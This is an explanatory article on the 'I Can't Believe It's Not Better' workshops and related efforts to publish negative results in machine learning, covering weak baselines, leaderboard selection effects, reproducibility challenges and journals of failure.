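# I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) and the movement for negative results and reproducibility in machine learning

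## What ICBINB is and what it objects to

I Can't Believe It's Not Better (ICBINB) is a series of workshops for machine learning research that failed in an informative way. A workshop in this field is a short event attached to a conference, with its own call for papers and reviewers. ICBINB began at NeurIPS in December 2020, and its 2026 edition took place at ICLR in April. Both are among the field's largest conferences. ICBINB's organisers have also run a monthly online seminar, and some of the workshop papers later appear in published proceedings.

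The organisers object to what the main conferences reward. A typical machine learning paper proposes a method, runs it on a benchmark (a fixed task, dataset and score used to compare methods) and reports the scores in a table with the best in bold. On the 2025 ICBINB website, the organisers argue that research in the field has more to offer than "tables with bold numbers". In their invitation to NeurIPS's *ICBINB In-Person Meet-Up*, an informal gathering in 2022, they also complained that the metrics behind those numbers are sometimes unsuitable for the task. A researcher whose method comes second on the benchmark may have learned something but has little hope of publishing it, so the next team to have the same idea will probably spend months repeating the work.

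### What counts as a negative result

*Position*, an argument by Karl, Kemeter and colleagues (2024) for publishing more negative results, defines the term through a null hypothesis, the default claim that an experiment tries to overturn. According to the paper, the usual null hypothesis in machine learning is that a proposed method does not predict significantly better than existing methods on a relevant set of problems. An experiment that overturns this claim gives a positive result, while a sound experiment that cannot overturn it gives a negative one. Calls to publish negative results do not extend to the many experiments that fail because of a bug or a careless design. A negative result does not prove that the method is no good, since a small experiment can miss a real gain, so it is more informative when the researchers tried hard to make the method work.

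Karl and colleagues distinguish two kinds of negative result. In a novel-method negative result, a new method fails to beat the existing ones. At the 2022 NeurIPS workshop *I Can't Believe It's Not Better*, for example, Rebecca Saul presented Lempel-Ziv Networks, a neural-network version of a compression-based technique for very long sequences, which could not meaningfully improve on a standard recurrent network. In an existing-method negative result, an established method performs worse than people believed. At the same workshop, Piersilvio De Bartolomeis reported that certified defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee against certain small malicious changes to a model's input, were less accurate, less robust and less fair than defences without the guarantee.

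Karl and colleagues think reviewers are more receptive to papers that show the shortcomings of established methods, and some of these papers have been very influential. In 1994 Bengio and colleagues described how the training signal in recurrent networks fades as it passes back through many steps. Three years later Hochreiter and Schmidhuber designed the long short-term memory network to fix this problem.

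All of these comparisons depend on the baseline, the existing method against which researchers measure a new one. A weak baseline (outdated, badly tuned or unfairly handicapped) can make a useless method look like an advance. Sheheryar Zaidi's talk in the 2022 programme shows how much the choice of baseline can affect a result. Zaidi trained over 15,000 image classifiers to test re-initialisation, which resets parts of a network during training. It consistently helped networks that used no other technique against overfitting, and a paper that tested only those would have reported a success. It added little or nothing to networks that already used a carefully tuned set of such techniques, except when the training labels were noisy.

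A reproduction checks a published result by repeating the experiment with the same data and method. A replication tests the underlying claim again with a new implementation, new data or both. Either can produce a negative result about an existing method. Such a result then faces publication bias, the tendency of journals and conferences to publish positive results more often than negative ones.

### Six themes in six years

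NeurIPS's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better!* announcement describes the experience behind the name. A researcher has a beautiful idea, the literature supports it and the code has no bugs, but it still does not work. The first workshop covered only probabilistic machine learning, which builds models from explicit assumptions about uncertainty. The organisers, among them David Blei, Finale Doshi-Velez and Hanna Wallach, chose this narrow scope partly to bring together experts who share a vocabulary. They also chose it because work on a probabilistic model divides into modelling assumptions, inference (computing what the data imply under those assumptions) and model checking, so a critic can ask which stage failed.

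I Can't Believe It's Not Better (2021) described that year's edition as a workshop for "beautiful" ideas that should have worked. Much of the workshop was about the research process. Small groups discussed the role of beauty, the "file drawer" where unpublished results end up, and the incentives behind reviewing and benchmarks. The questions for I Can't Believe It's Not Better's *Panel* (2021) included whether machine learning is a science, a technology, both or neither. The answer matters to much of the workshop's case, because a higher score is a reasonable goal for a technology but a poor substitute for an explanation in a science.

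In 2022 the organisers asked for scientific work on deep learning in the form of "empirical falsification". Authors were to state a hypothesis, drawn from first principles or earlier work, and then refute it by experiment. The organisers argued that deep networks are too complex for theory alone, and that the field undervalues experimental work that neither proves a theorem nor proposes a method. Abhishek Moturu's talk on cancer screening that year is the sort of work they had in mind. A model for finding tumours in whole-body MRI scans gave promising results when tested on small patches of the scans, a common way to evaluate such models, but it missed over half of the tumour sections when applied to whole scans.

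The theme for 2023 was foundation models, the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT. ICBINB's *Call for Papers* (2023) criticised "leaderboard-ism", the pursuit of a higher place in the rankings, and offered "slow science" as the alternative. The organisers asked for papers on the failures of foundation models and on where older techniques would remain useful alongside them.

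The 2025 edition took place at ICLR in Singapore, and the series stayed with ICLR for 2026. Neither the organisers' website nor ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* page for 2025 gives a reason for leaving NeurIPS. The 2025 theme was applied deep learning, and the new argument for it was that people in medicine, robotics or education mostly discuss their failures within their own fields, although the causes (such as data that shift after deployment or unreliable labels) may be the same across fields. The 2026 theme was where large language models need to improve.

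Between workshops, the organisers used online seminars to try to get established researchers to talk about their own failures. Ruiz (2022) explained in *ICBINB Monthly Seminar Series Talk* that the seminars were about the "stuck" phase of research, and that speakers would describe beautiful ideas that had not worked or theory that had not matched practice. Ruiz was announcing a talk by Doshi-Velez on interpretable machine learning, with examples of what her group got right and what it could have done better. The series was still running in February 2023, when ICBINB announced Stephan Mandt as the next speaker.

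### How a paper gets in

The 2020 ICBINB call set out a procedure that later editions have broadly kept. Authors first chose between two tracks. The track named after the workshop took novel-method negative results, meaning unexpected failures of new approaches. Authors were welcome to explain the failure but didn't have to, provided they could show why it was of interest. They also had to criticise their own method, and the organisers encouraged ablation studies, in which researchers remove one component at a time to see which matter. The other track, "Questioning default practices", took problems with anything in common use. It was broader than Karl and colleagues' existing-method category because misleading metrics and unsuitable datasets qualified as well as disappointing methods.

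Authors then uploaded an anonymous paper of up to eight pages by mid-October, and the organisers promised a decision by the end of the month. Reviewers judged each paper on five criteria:

- clarity of writing
- rigour and transparency in the scientific process
- vulnerability and honesty in discussion, particularly where the authors were writing about their own method
- quality of the discussion of limitations
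- significance of new insights

Performance was not among the review criteria. Reviewers nominated exceptionally rigorous papers for the Proceedings of Machine Learning Research (PMLR), a series that publishes conference and workshop volumes. The workshop could therefore accept a paper as an interesting failure without publishing it in PMLR.

By 2023 ICBINB had dropped "vulnerability and honesty" from its criteria, added reproducibility of results, and changed "significance" to "novelty and significance". It now had two prizes: the Entropic Award went to the negative result that surprised reviewers most, and the Didactic Award to the best-explained paper. The 2026 call is stricter about content. A full paper must contain a precisely stated problem, a solution from the earlier literature, the negative outcome with quantitative evidence (error bars, computing budget, random seeds), and an investigation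 of why the solution failed. In 2020, authors could leave the cause open if the failure was interesting enough. They still do not need a definite answer, but they now have to look for one. They must also disclose any use of large language models.

They had less room for all this, though, because the limit had fallen from eight pages to four. A two-page "tiny paper" option did not require all four elements. ICBINB's *reviewer guidelines* for 2026 list fewer criteria than the call: rigour, novelty and significance, clarity, and fit with the theme. They omit reproducibility, which the call includes. Reviewers also did not have to read the appendix, where a four-page paper is likely to keep its experimental details. The emphasis on novelty and surprise still leaves no obvious place to publish dull failures, which most researchers have.

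The workshop is small and accepts most submissions. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2026) report in *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* that it reviewed 43 papers in 2025, including three written by their own AI system with the organisers' consent. They put the acceptance rate at 70%, compared with 32% for the main ICLR conference, which implies about 30 accepted papers. PMLR's *Proceedings on "I Can't Believe It's Not Better"* (2025) contains 14 papers, on subjects from translation into Nigerian Pidgin to fire detection. For 2026, ICLR's *I Can't Believe It's Not Better* (2026) page lists 36 groups of authors below the day's programme, apparently those of the accepted papers, but doesn't give the number of submissions.

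### A worked example: forecasting demand in the cloud

The first paper in the 2025 volume, *Performance of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models on Cloud Data* (Toner, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports a negative result for an existing method. It tests models that developers train on large collections of data and then offer as general forecasters. "Zero-shot" means that the model makes forecasts without any training on the user's own data. This would be very useful to cloud computing companies, because they need to predict demand to add capacity in time, and many of their data series don't last long enough to train a model on. Developers had claimed that the approach works across many domains, including cloud data.

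The team, at a Huawei research centre in Edinburgh, used 30 days of data on requests to four of the company's data centres, divided into five-minute steps. They chose the data before studying any forecasting model, so they could not have picked the series on which the models did worst. They then gave six models 520 steps at a time (about 43 hours) to predict the next 30, 96 or 336 steps.

The two baselines were a linear model, refitted every 200 steps on all the data so far, and the naive seasonal forecaster, which copies the last day forward.

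The measure of error was the mean absolute scaled error. It divides the average error of a forecast by the average difference between values one day apart in the stretch of data that the model has just seen. Lower is better. These are the scores for forecasts of 96 steps, or eight hours:

| Forecaster | Data centre 1 | Data centre 2 | Data centre 3 | Data centre 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive seasonal | 1.875 | 1.398 | 1.179 | 1.299 |
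| Linear | 1.994 | 1.550 | 1.153 | 1.578 |
| VisionTS | 1.966 | 1.711 | 1.431 | 1.424 |
| TTM | 2.275 | 2.396 | 1.943 | 2.369 |
| Moirai | 2.656 | 3.642 | 2.682 | 2.605 |
| Chronos | 5.622 | 4.342 | 2.806 | 2.852 |
| TimesFM | 5.754 | 5.057 | 3.466 | 2.667 |
| Mamba4Cast | 5.618 | 6.718 | 3.994 | 3.917 |

Copying yesterday beat all six models, here and in the other eight combinations of data centre and forecast length. Toner and colleagues also write that none of the models did as well as either baseline, and their own figures do not bear this out: VisionTS beat the linear model in five of the twelve combinations. (Negative results can be oversold too.)

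The paper is most useful where it examines the reasons for these results. VisionTS, the best of the six models, did well because it more or less copied the previous day's values, as the naive forecaster does. On the first data centre, the two sets of forecasts had a median correlation of 0.9992. In a typical case, TimesFM, Chronos and Mamba4Cast missed an obvious daily pattern, and TTM caught the rough shape but missed the spike in demand, which a cloud operator most needs to know about. Moirai's forecasts could change from sensible to chaotic and back when its input shifted by a single five-minute step.

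I would not be the only reader to wonder whether the contest was fair.

The naive forecaster was built to repeat the daily pattern, whereas the models had to infer it from less than two days of data. The linear model, unlike the zero-shot models, was trained on these series. Toner and colleagues also used the "tiny" version of Chronos and the "small" version of Moirai, and all the data came from one company. These caveats don't make the models more useful to an operator who wants to use them as they are, because any operator knows that demand follows the time of day. They do limit what can be concluded from the result about the approach in general, as does the paper's age. *Evaluating Accuracy and Probabilistic Reliability of Zero-Shot Time Series Foundation Models* (2026) cites the paper alongside newer models, such as TiRex and Sundial, that were not in the original test.

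A practical first step for someone with a forecasting problem is to run the copy-yesterday forecast, which took 20 seconds on the first data centre's shortest forecasts, against 52 for TTM, the fastest of the six models. If a foundation model does about as well, the next step is to check whether it is producing the same forecasts. Toner and colleagues have released their dataset, so developers who think a newer model would do better can test it on the same data.

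## How rewarding winning scores can distort the record

A field that publishes mostly wins can fill its literature with false successes even if nobody cheats. Some methods score well by luck, and those scores are more likely to be published when conferences favor the teams that won, or when a single team tries several versions of a method and reports the best.

### How luck becomes a result

Suppose 20 teams independently test the same useless idea at the 5% significance level, so that each has a 5% chance of a false success. The chance that all 20 correctly find nothing is 0.95^20, or about 36%, so the chance of at least one false success is about 64%. If one team gets a false success and only that team publishes, readers see one respectable experiment in favour of the idea and none of the 19 against it.

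The damage also depends on how many of the tested ideas work. Suppose researchers test 100 ideas, ten of which work, and their experiments detect a working idea 80% of the time and wrongly pass a useless one 5% of the time. On average, they will get eight true successes and, from the 90 useless ideas, 4.5 false ones. More than a third of the successes are then false, although every team kept to the 5% level.

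Suppose a single team tests ten variants of a model, each with a true accuracy of 80%, and uses a separate set of 1,000 test items for each. The standard error, or typical chance variation in a score, is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 1,000), about 1.3 percentage points. The highest of ten independent scores is on average about 1.5 standard errors above the true accuracy, so the team should expect its top-scoring variant to score about 82%, two points too high. A rival team that tried only one variant of an equally good model would expect to score 80% and would usually lose.

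In practice the variants nearly always share one test set, which lowers the second figure. An easy test set raises all ten scores without helping any variant beat the others, so only luck particular to each variant inflates the winner's score. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.7 reduces it from about two points to about one. A bigger test set also reduces the inflation. With 10,000 items per variant, the original two points would fall to 0.6.

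For this reason *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) finds little cause for concern when researchers design all their models in advance and score them once on a test set of that size. The greater worry is adaptation, in which researchers repeatedly use test scores to design the next model. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) recommends keeping the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. But according to *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026), researchers commonly choose a model's settings by their test scores, perhaps because they assume that the comparison is fair if everyone does it.

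Gencoglu, van Gils and colleagues (2019), in *HARK Side of Deep Learning*, describe the extreme version of this habit, jokingly called "grad student descent" after gradient descent, the usual algorithm for training neural networks. Students modify an existing model by trial and error until its score improves slightly, and the team then invents an explanation and presents it as the original hypothesis. The paper is an argument by researchers in the field and doesn't measure how often this happens.

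### An audit of fluid simulation

McGreivy and Hakim (2024) measured the distortion in one subfield in *Weak baselines and reporting biases lead to overoptimism in machine learning*. Engineers use partial differential equations to describe the flow of fluids, such as air around a wing. Standard numerical solvers can take a long time to approximate the solutions, so many researchers have trained neural networks to do it faster. McGreivy and Hakim searched for every paper that compared the speed of such a network with that of a standard solver, and found 82. Of these, 76 claimed that the network outperformed the solver, four reported that it did worse, and two reported similar or mixed results.

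McGreivy and Hakim then checked whether the 76 wins came from fair comparisons. They required the neural network and the standard solver to have either equal accuracy or equal running time. A standard solver can run orders of magnitude faster at lower accuracy, for instance on a coarser grid, so comparing a rough neural network with a solver set to high precision exaggerates the network's speed advantage. They also required the standard solver to be an efficient one for the equation. Sixty of the 76 papers, or 79%, broke at least one of these rules and so had a weak baseline. Two more were doubtful, and the 14 that passed tended to report smaller gains.

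A method that beat a weak baseline might still beat a strong one, so McGreivy and Hakim re-ran ten of the comparisons with better solvers. The stronger baseline won seven of the ten. The speed-up claimed in the review's most-cited paper fell from up to 1,000 times to seven times. Another claimed thousandfold speed-up became a tenfold slowdown, and a method described as up to 12 times faster was 35 to 500 times slower. Most of the ten were highly cited papers on fairly simple problems, so the seven-in-ten rate may not hold for the rest.

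Weak baselines exaggerate the wins, but they don't explain why there were so few losses. Two possible reasons are publication bias and outcome reporting bias, which means selectively reporting the measurements that came out well within a study. McGreivy and Hakim found signs of both. In their random sample of papers on solving these equations with machine learning, 232 abstracts mentioned experimental results. Of these, 220 mentioned only positive results, 12 mentioned both positive and negative results, and none mentioned only negative ones. When they read the 82 papers closely, they also found authors who gave running times for some equations but not others, or who used a weaker baseline in the abstract than in the main text.

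McGreivy and Hakim also examined papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular technique that specialists know to be slower than standard solvers on this kind of problem. If authors reported speed whatever the result, papers on this technique would mention it about as often as the others. The abstracts of 61 of the 76 winning papers (80%) compared speed or the amount of computation. Of 60 randomly chosen papers on physics-informed networks, only five (8%) did so in the abstract, and only seven did so anywhere.

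The contrast between the two groups partly reflects how they were selected. Only papers that compared speeds and claimed to win could enter the first group, while the second had no such condition, so the first would have scored higher even without any bias. The figure of seven in 60 is better evidence than the contrast. Most of these authors left out a comparison they had good reason to think they would lose, although some may have thought the answer too well known to repeat.

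The review's 79% figure can't be applied to machine learning as a whole. The review covers one subfield up to April 2023, its search was partly informal, and two people with strong views on the subject judged the papers, though they passed papers when they were unsure. McGreivy and Hakim also blame the overoptimism partly on causes specific to the subfield. Few machine learning researchers know numerical analysis well enough to choose the best solver, and numerical analysts have published few benchmarks to guide them. But overoptimism isn't confined to fluids. McGreivy and Hakim cite a compilation by Kapoor and Narayanan of reproducibility problems in 294 papers across 17 fields.

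### Leaderboards and hidden attempts

A public leaderboard still leaves room for selection, though it should solve the problem of weak baselines because nobody can handicap a rival's model. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan et al., 2025) studied Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors type a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. A statistical model converts the votes into a score adjusted for each opponent's strength. The team combined records of two million contests, covering 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025.

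"The Leaderboard Illusion" found that Chatbot Arena allowed some companies to test several model variants privately and publish only the best score. Meta tested 27 variants shortly before it released Llama 4. Google had ten private variants in the first three months of 2025, and academic laboratories had none.

To test the effect of chance, Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model. The copies scored 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. Each score had a margin of error of about 20 points, so the gap is unsurprising, but a company that could discard the lower score would rise several places without improving its model. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them. Some of that gap may reflect a real difference in quality, and choosing a better model is a legitimate use of testing. The paper's simulations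 are harder to use because it reports a gain of about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 points from 20 variants in another.

Companies with many models on the site also collect more of its prompts, which they can use for training. In an experiment, Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a model's training mix from zero to 70%. The model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test that resembles the Arena, rose from 23.5% to 49.9%, while its performance on other tasks improved little. This is benchmark chasing, the pursuit of a higher score rather than of understanding. Most of the team worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, and they acknowledge that submitting models there prompted the study.

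In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) calculated how many hidden attempts a developer could have made before a published lead stopped being statistically significant, depending on how similar the model variants were. In their scenarios, trying 27 related variants gives a developer as many chances of a lucky win as trying five to 19 independent ones. They also examined 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranked models by their average score on six fixed benchmarks. In 391 pairs, the higher model's lead was not statistically significant even assuming no hidden attempts.

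Hidden selection hardly matters for those pairs, because neither model had a reliable lead. The first-placed model was one of the three exceptions. Its lead would lose statistical support if the developer had privately tried 20 variants whose scores had a correlation of 0.56, and outsiders cannot know whether it did. Neighbours are the hardest models to tell apart, so the audit is weak evidence about models that are 50 places apart.

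Even a significant lead can be narrow in another sense. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, compared the top models on ten leaderboards, in areas from language to video generation, and applied three tests to each pair:

- The average gap had to exceed a fifth of the standard deviation of the gaps on individual tasks.
- The winner had to come out ahead on more than 60% of the tasks.
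- The order had to survive the removal of any fifth of the tasks.

Depending on the leaderboard, between 39% and 75% of the pairs failed at least one test. For the same forecasting models and datasets, the failure rate rose from 62% with absolute errors to 75% with squared errors, which allow one bad dataset to dominate the average. A model that fails these tests may still be the best on average, and that may be all a user wants. Oh objects to the phrase "state of the art", which suggests something broader than the best average and often appears in over 30% of abstracts at major conferences.

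Many researchers would not be surprised by any of this. In *On Challenges in Evaluation Methodology*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) reviewed 257 papers on evaluation published since 1981, and the concerns they list include a 1997 warning about test-set reuse. In *The Trust Paradox*, Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin (2026) interviewed eight computer scientists and concluded that all of them distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. However, their chart records this attitude for only six, and five of the eight had barely heard of leaderboards beforehand. More usefully, all three interviewees in natural language processing said that reviewers expected comparisons with state-of-the-art models, while those in human–computer interaction, systems and privacy reported no such pressure. Eight interviews can't show how common this is, but they suggest why a researcher might pursue a high ranking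 without trusting the leaderboard.

### Why benchmarks have held up better than feared

Two studies from 2019 found that test set scores had largely remained meaningful, even after thousands of researchers had adapted their models to the same test set for a decade.

In *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019) built new test sets for two heavily used image benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, by repeating the original collection and labelling procedures. They then tested models from the previous decade. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, as it might if the models had been adapted to the old tests. But their ranking barely changed, and newer models, whose designers had had the most opportunity to adapt to the old tests, lost less than older ones. Each extra point on the old test went with about 1.1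 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 for CIFAR-10.

Adaptation would have produced the opposite pattern, so Recht and colleagues concluded that their new pictures were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest candidate pictures, the scores almost exactly matched the original ImageNet scores.

Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, looked beyond images and studied 120 competitions on the website Kaggle. Kaggle randomly divides each test set into a public part, which gives contestants a running score, and a private part, which decides the winner. A contestant who had merely adapted to the public part would do worse on the private one. The two scores agreed closely in most competitions, and even among the best entries they typically differed by less than one percentage point. Most of the exceptions had obvious defects,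 such as a public test set of only 90 items.

Part of the explanation is the correlation that reduced the two-point inflation to one. As the title of *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) suggests, a hundred similar models give fewer than a hundred separate chances to get lucky. Tests with many possible answers are also harder to exploit, according to research that *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) summarises. But the protection isn't complete. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) examined automated searches for the best settings and found some harm from excessive tuning in about 40% of them.

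These studies address a narrower question than McGreivy and Hakim did. A new test set can show whether models have adapted to the old one, but not whether a baseline was badly chosen or an experiment went unpublished. Unlike most conference authors, Kaggle contestants also have a reason not to chase the public score, because they know a hidden test will decide the prize. And in the ImageNet study, only the coarse ranking of the models held up. On the new pictures, the first-place model fell to third, and the fourth-place model, which had trailed it by only 0.4 points on the old test, rose to first.

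There is a positive case for benchmarks as well. Bernard Koch and David Peterson, in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture* (2024), credit them with a role in the rise of deep learning. A shared score lets people with an unfashionable method win an argument without first converting the sceptics to their theory. The ImageNet data illustrate the point. AlexNet, the network that made deep learning's reputation in 2012, beat an older technique by 21 points on the original test and by 20 on the new one. (Recht and colleagues' version of the older technique performed well below its published score, so part of that lead comes from a weak baseline.)

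Machine learning's gains in capability are real, but not every comparison between models can be trusted. A 20-point lead that reappears on fresh data and the broad ranking of a decade's models both deserve a good deal of confidence, while a half-point lead over a baseline that the winning team tuned itself deserves very little.

### A comparison from psychology

Nobody keeps a list of unpublished machine learning experiments, so it is hard to say how many negative results are missing. Psychologists know more about the scale of their problem. Bell and Kampman (2021), in *Perspectives on Machine Learning from Psychology's Reproducibility Crisis*, cite a survey of over 2,000 psychologists in which 67% admitted to selective reporting. Some psychology journals now offer registered reports, in which they accept a paper based on its question and methods before anyone knows the results. This leaves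 neither the journal nor the author much reason to prefer a positive answer.

In *An Excess of Positive Results* (2021), Anne Scheel, Mitchell Schijen and Daniël Lakens compared 71 registered reports with 152 ordinary psychology papers. The first hypothesis was supported in 96% of the ordinary papers and 44% of the registered reports.

Nobody randomly assigned researchers to one format or the other. Psychologists may choose a registered report when they are unsure of the answer, and many of the 71 were replications of earlier findings that the researchers may have had reason to doubt. These differences in the questions must explain some of the 52-point gap, but probably not all of it. For ordinary papers to reach 96% without any selection, psychologists would need to be right about nearly every hypothesis they test, and their studies would need to be large enough to detect the effect nearly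 every time.

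## How other venues reward checking and failure

Registered reports address publication bias before an experiment begins. Most remedies machine learning researchers have tried start later, after someone has checked a published claim or found that a promising idea failed. That person needs somewhere to publish the result, preferably somewhere that will help their career.

### The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge

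Joelle Pineau, a computer scientist at McGill University, launched the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) at ICLR in 2018. Participants picked a paper, tried to reproduce it and reported what happened. The challenge made a good class project, and the University of Amsterdam built a course called FACT AI around it, according to *MLRC 2026*, NeurIPS's announcement of this year's edition.

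Edward Raff's *A Step Toward Quantifying Independently Reproducible Machine Learning Research* (2019) gave an early estimate of how many papers would pass such a check. Raff tried to replicate 255 papers published between 1984 and 2017 by writing new code from the text, without looking at any released code, and succeeded with 63.5% of them. The papers were not a random sample, so the figure can't be generalized to the whole field. A failure could mean that the original result was wrong, that the paper left out an important detail, or that Raff made a mistake.

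To calculate a percentage, Raff had to count every paper as either a success or a failure. MLRC's organisers moved away from this because a paper usually makes several claims. Suppose a paper claims that a training method is more accurate than the old one and works on any kind of image. A second team might confirm the gain in accuracy on the original photographs but find no gain on medical scans. Labelling the paper either "reproducible" or "not reproducible" would hide one of these findings. The organisers write that the most insightful submissions had always tested specific claims, extended them to new settings and reported the results with some nuance. They now ask for this kind of work, and they value a well-documented failure to reproduce a result as highly as a confirmation.

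Getting people to reproduce papers was harder, because a reproduction earns little credit in a field that rewards new methods. The organisers of the Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge (MLRC) spent several years increasing that credit. They published the early reports in ReScience C, an open journal for reproductions and replications in computational science. In 2022 and 2023 they arranged for authors to present posters at NeurIPS. In October 2023 *Transactions on Machine Learning Research* (TMLR), a journal with open, year-round peer review, announced a partnership with MLRC, and MLRC papers have gone through TMLR since. Sinha (2024), the general chair, then invited authors to MLRC's first in-person conference, a one-day event at Princeton in August 2025. For 2026, MLRC became an official NeurIPS track.

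Authors can't submit papers directly to the track. TMLR must first accept the paper, either as it stands or with minor revisions, and for 2026 the decision had to arrive by 30 September. The MLRC committee then checks that the paper fits the track and decides whether it will be a talk or a poster, a step that NeurIPS's *Call for Reproducibility Papers* describes as a "light compatibility review". TMLR's reviewers therefore do nearly all the scientific judging. Authors get time to revise, which a conference deadline rarely allows, and they have a full journal paper even if the committee turns them down. The disadvantage is that they must get through two reviews to present at the conference.

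The call also limits what authors gain. Their papers belong to TMLR's proceedings, not NeurIPS's, and they can present only in Sydney, although the conference also has sites in Atlanta and Paris this year. The claims they check must come from papers published in 2025 or later, which keeps the work topical but excludes older papers that thousands of researchers may have built on.

The Machine Learning Reproducibility Challenge's *MLRC 2026* (2026) page lists 16 accepted papers, due to be presented on 10 December. NeurIPS (2026) selected 64 TMLR papers for its Journal Track, which takes work on any subject. Four of the 16 MLRC papers cover only two originals. Two teams examined a paper on interpreting bilinear MLPs, a type of neural network, and two examined a fairness technique called FACTER. Having two teams examine the same paper helps check the teams' own work, but it reduces the number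 of published claims that anybody tests. One of the year's awards went to a critique, discussed below, of a prominent language-model method.

TMLR's capacity could become a problem too. In June 2026 TMLR announced annual limits on submissions per author because it was receiving so many papers. Such a limit might catch a teacher who supervises several student reproductions a year and signs all of them as a co-author. (The two FACTER papers have a co-author in common.)

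### The Journal of Trial and Error

The Journal of Trial and Error published its first issue in December 2020, the month of the first ICBINB workshop. The two seem to have developed separately. *Trial & Error Symposium 2025*, a report on an event held by the journal's parent organisation, the Center of Trial & Error, does not list ICBINB among the collaborators it names. A dozen students in Utrecht spent two years setting up the journal, which accepts work from every discipline, including the humanities.

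The first editorial, *Science Fails. Let's Publish* by Devine, Bautista Perpinya and colleagues (2020), blames an "impact-or-perish" culture for the gap between the research people do and the research they publish. Scientists whose study fails can leave it unpublished or present it as a success, and the journal is meant to give them another option.

The editorial distinguishes methodological errors from conceptual flaws. Methodological errors are practical mistakes in procedure, observation or statistics. De Groot's article in the first issue gives an example, discussing problems with the Balloon Analogue Risk Task, a psychological test of risk-taking in which people earn money by pumping up a virtual balloon and lose the money if it bursts. Conceptual flaws are mistakes in how researchers understand what they are studying, and they are revealed when an experiment conflicts with the theory.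 In machine learning, using a score that rewards the wrong behaviour would be a methodological error. If the score was sound and the method failed because the theory behind it was wrong, the flaw would be conceptual.

The journal is interested in errors, but not in careless work. In *Illuminating 'the ugly side of science'*, Brazil quotes the editor-in-chief, Sarahanne Field, who wants studies that were methodologically sound but produced something unexpected. Such a study can still contain an error. For example, a team might carefully apply a standard test and then discover that the test doesn't measure what everyone assumed.

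The journal began with four kinds of article:

- **Empirical articles** report negative, mixed or unexpected results, and may be incomplete or lack a tidy story.
- **Reflection articles** accompany the empirical ones. Another scholar, sometimes a philosopher or a historian, discusses what the failure means, and the original authors can reply.
- **Meta-research articles** deal with problems in how people do research, as De Groot's does.
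- **Rejected grant applications** appear with the anonymous reviewers' comments. One in the first issue, by Veronika Cheplygina, proposed using crowds to find abnormalities in medical scans.

At least two experts from the author's field review each empirical article without knowing who wrote it, and the journal later publishes their reviews. Authors pay nothing and get a citable article that anyone can read. The journal's most original feature is the reflection article, which brings in someone who had no stake in the idea. ICBINB now also requires an investigation of the failure, but the authors do it themselves.

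For machine learning researchers, the main drawback of a general journal of failure is its readership. Others in the field look mostly at conferences, so they could easily miss a warning published in the journal. The editors have also had trouble deciding which failures are best. At the symposium in October 2025, the Center of Trial & Error gave an award for a published failure and chose the winner by lottery from a shortlist of four, because it had no objective criteria yet. Every venue of this kind faces a similar difficulty, since reviewers who stop ranking papers by benchmark scores, which are a crude measure, need another way to rank them.

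### A workshop for language research

The Workshop on Insights from Negative Results in NLP is ICBINB's closest relative. It also began in 2020, and it runs alongside the main natural language processing (NLP) conferences. Submissions are peer-reviewed, and accepted papers appear in the ACL Anthology, the standard archive for NLP research. The organisers have asked for failed ideas, unstable results and trivial baselines that do suspiciously well. The copy-yesterday forecast would have fit the last category. As is usual for workshops, a paper there carries less weight than one at the main conference.

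### A proposal for refutations

Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) want the main conferences to include critical work. Jessica Forde, an organiser of the 2020 ICBINB workshop, co-wrote their position paper, *Machine Learning Conferences Should Establish a "Refutations and Critiques" Track*.

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that peer review will always let some bad papers through, and they doubt that reforming it would help much. Their paper puts NeurIPS submissions in 2025 at over 27,000. Unpaid or conscripted reviewers have a few weeks to read their share, and finding a deep flaw and proving that it matters often takes longer. The paper therefore focuses on what happens after publication. Journals can print corrections or retract papers, but the big machine learning conferences generally leave that to the authors, who rarely volunteer. Critics end up posting on blogs and social media,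 where the outcome may depend on who has more followers.

One of their cases is *Privacy for Free*, which won an Outstanding Paper award in 2022 at ICML, another of the field's largest conferences. It was about dataset condensation, which replaces a large set of training data with a much smaller artificial one. The paper claimed that a model trained on the small set could perform well and also protect the privacy of the people in the original data. Carlini and colleagues replied in a preprint the same year. In their statistical tests, the method gave no more privacy than a naive baseline, and a widely used standard method did better. They also objected that one of the assumptions in the proof was stronger than the result being proved.

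Other critiques never become papers. Schaeffer and colleagues describe a new optimiser (the algorithm that adjusts a network's weights during training) whose inventors reported an improvement over a widely used one. The researcher Keller Jordan found that the inventors had tuned the older optimiser badly, the same weak-baseline problem as in the fluid simulations. Jordan posted the finding on Twitter but didn't write it up, saying that the research community would not value the paper.

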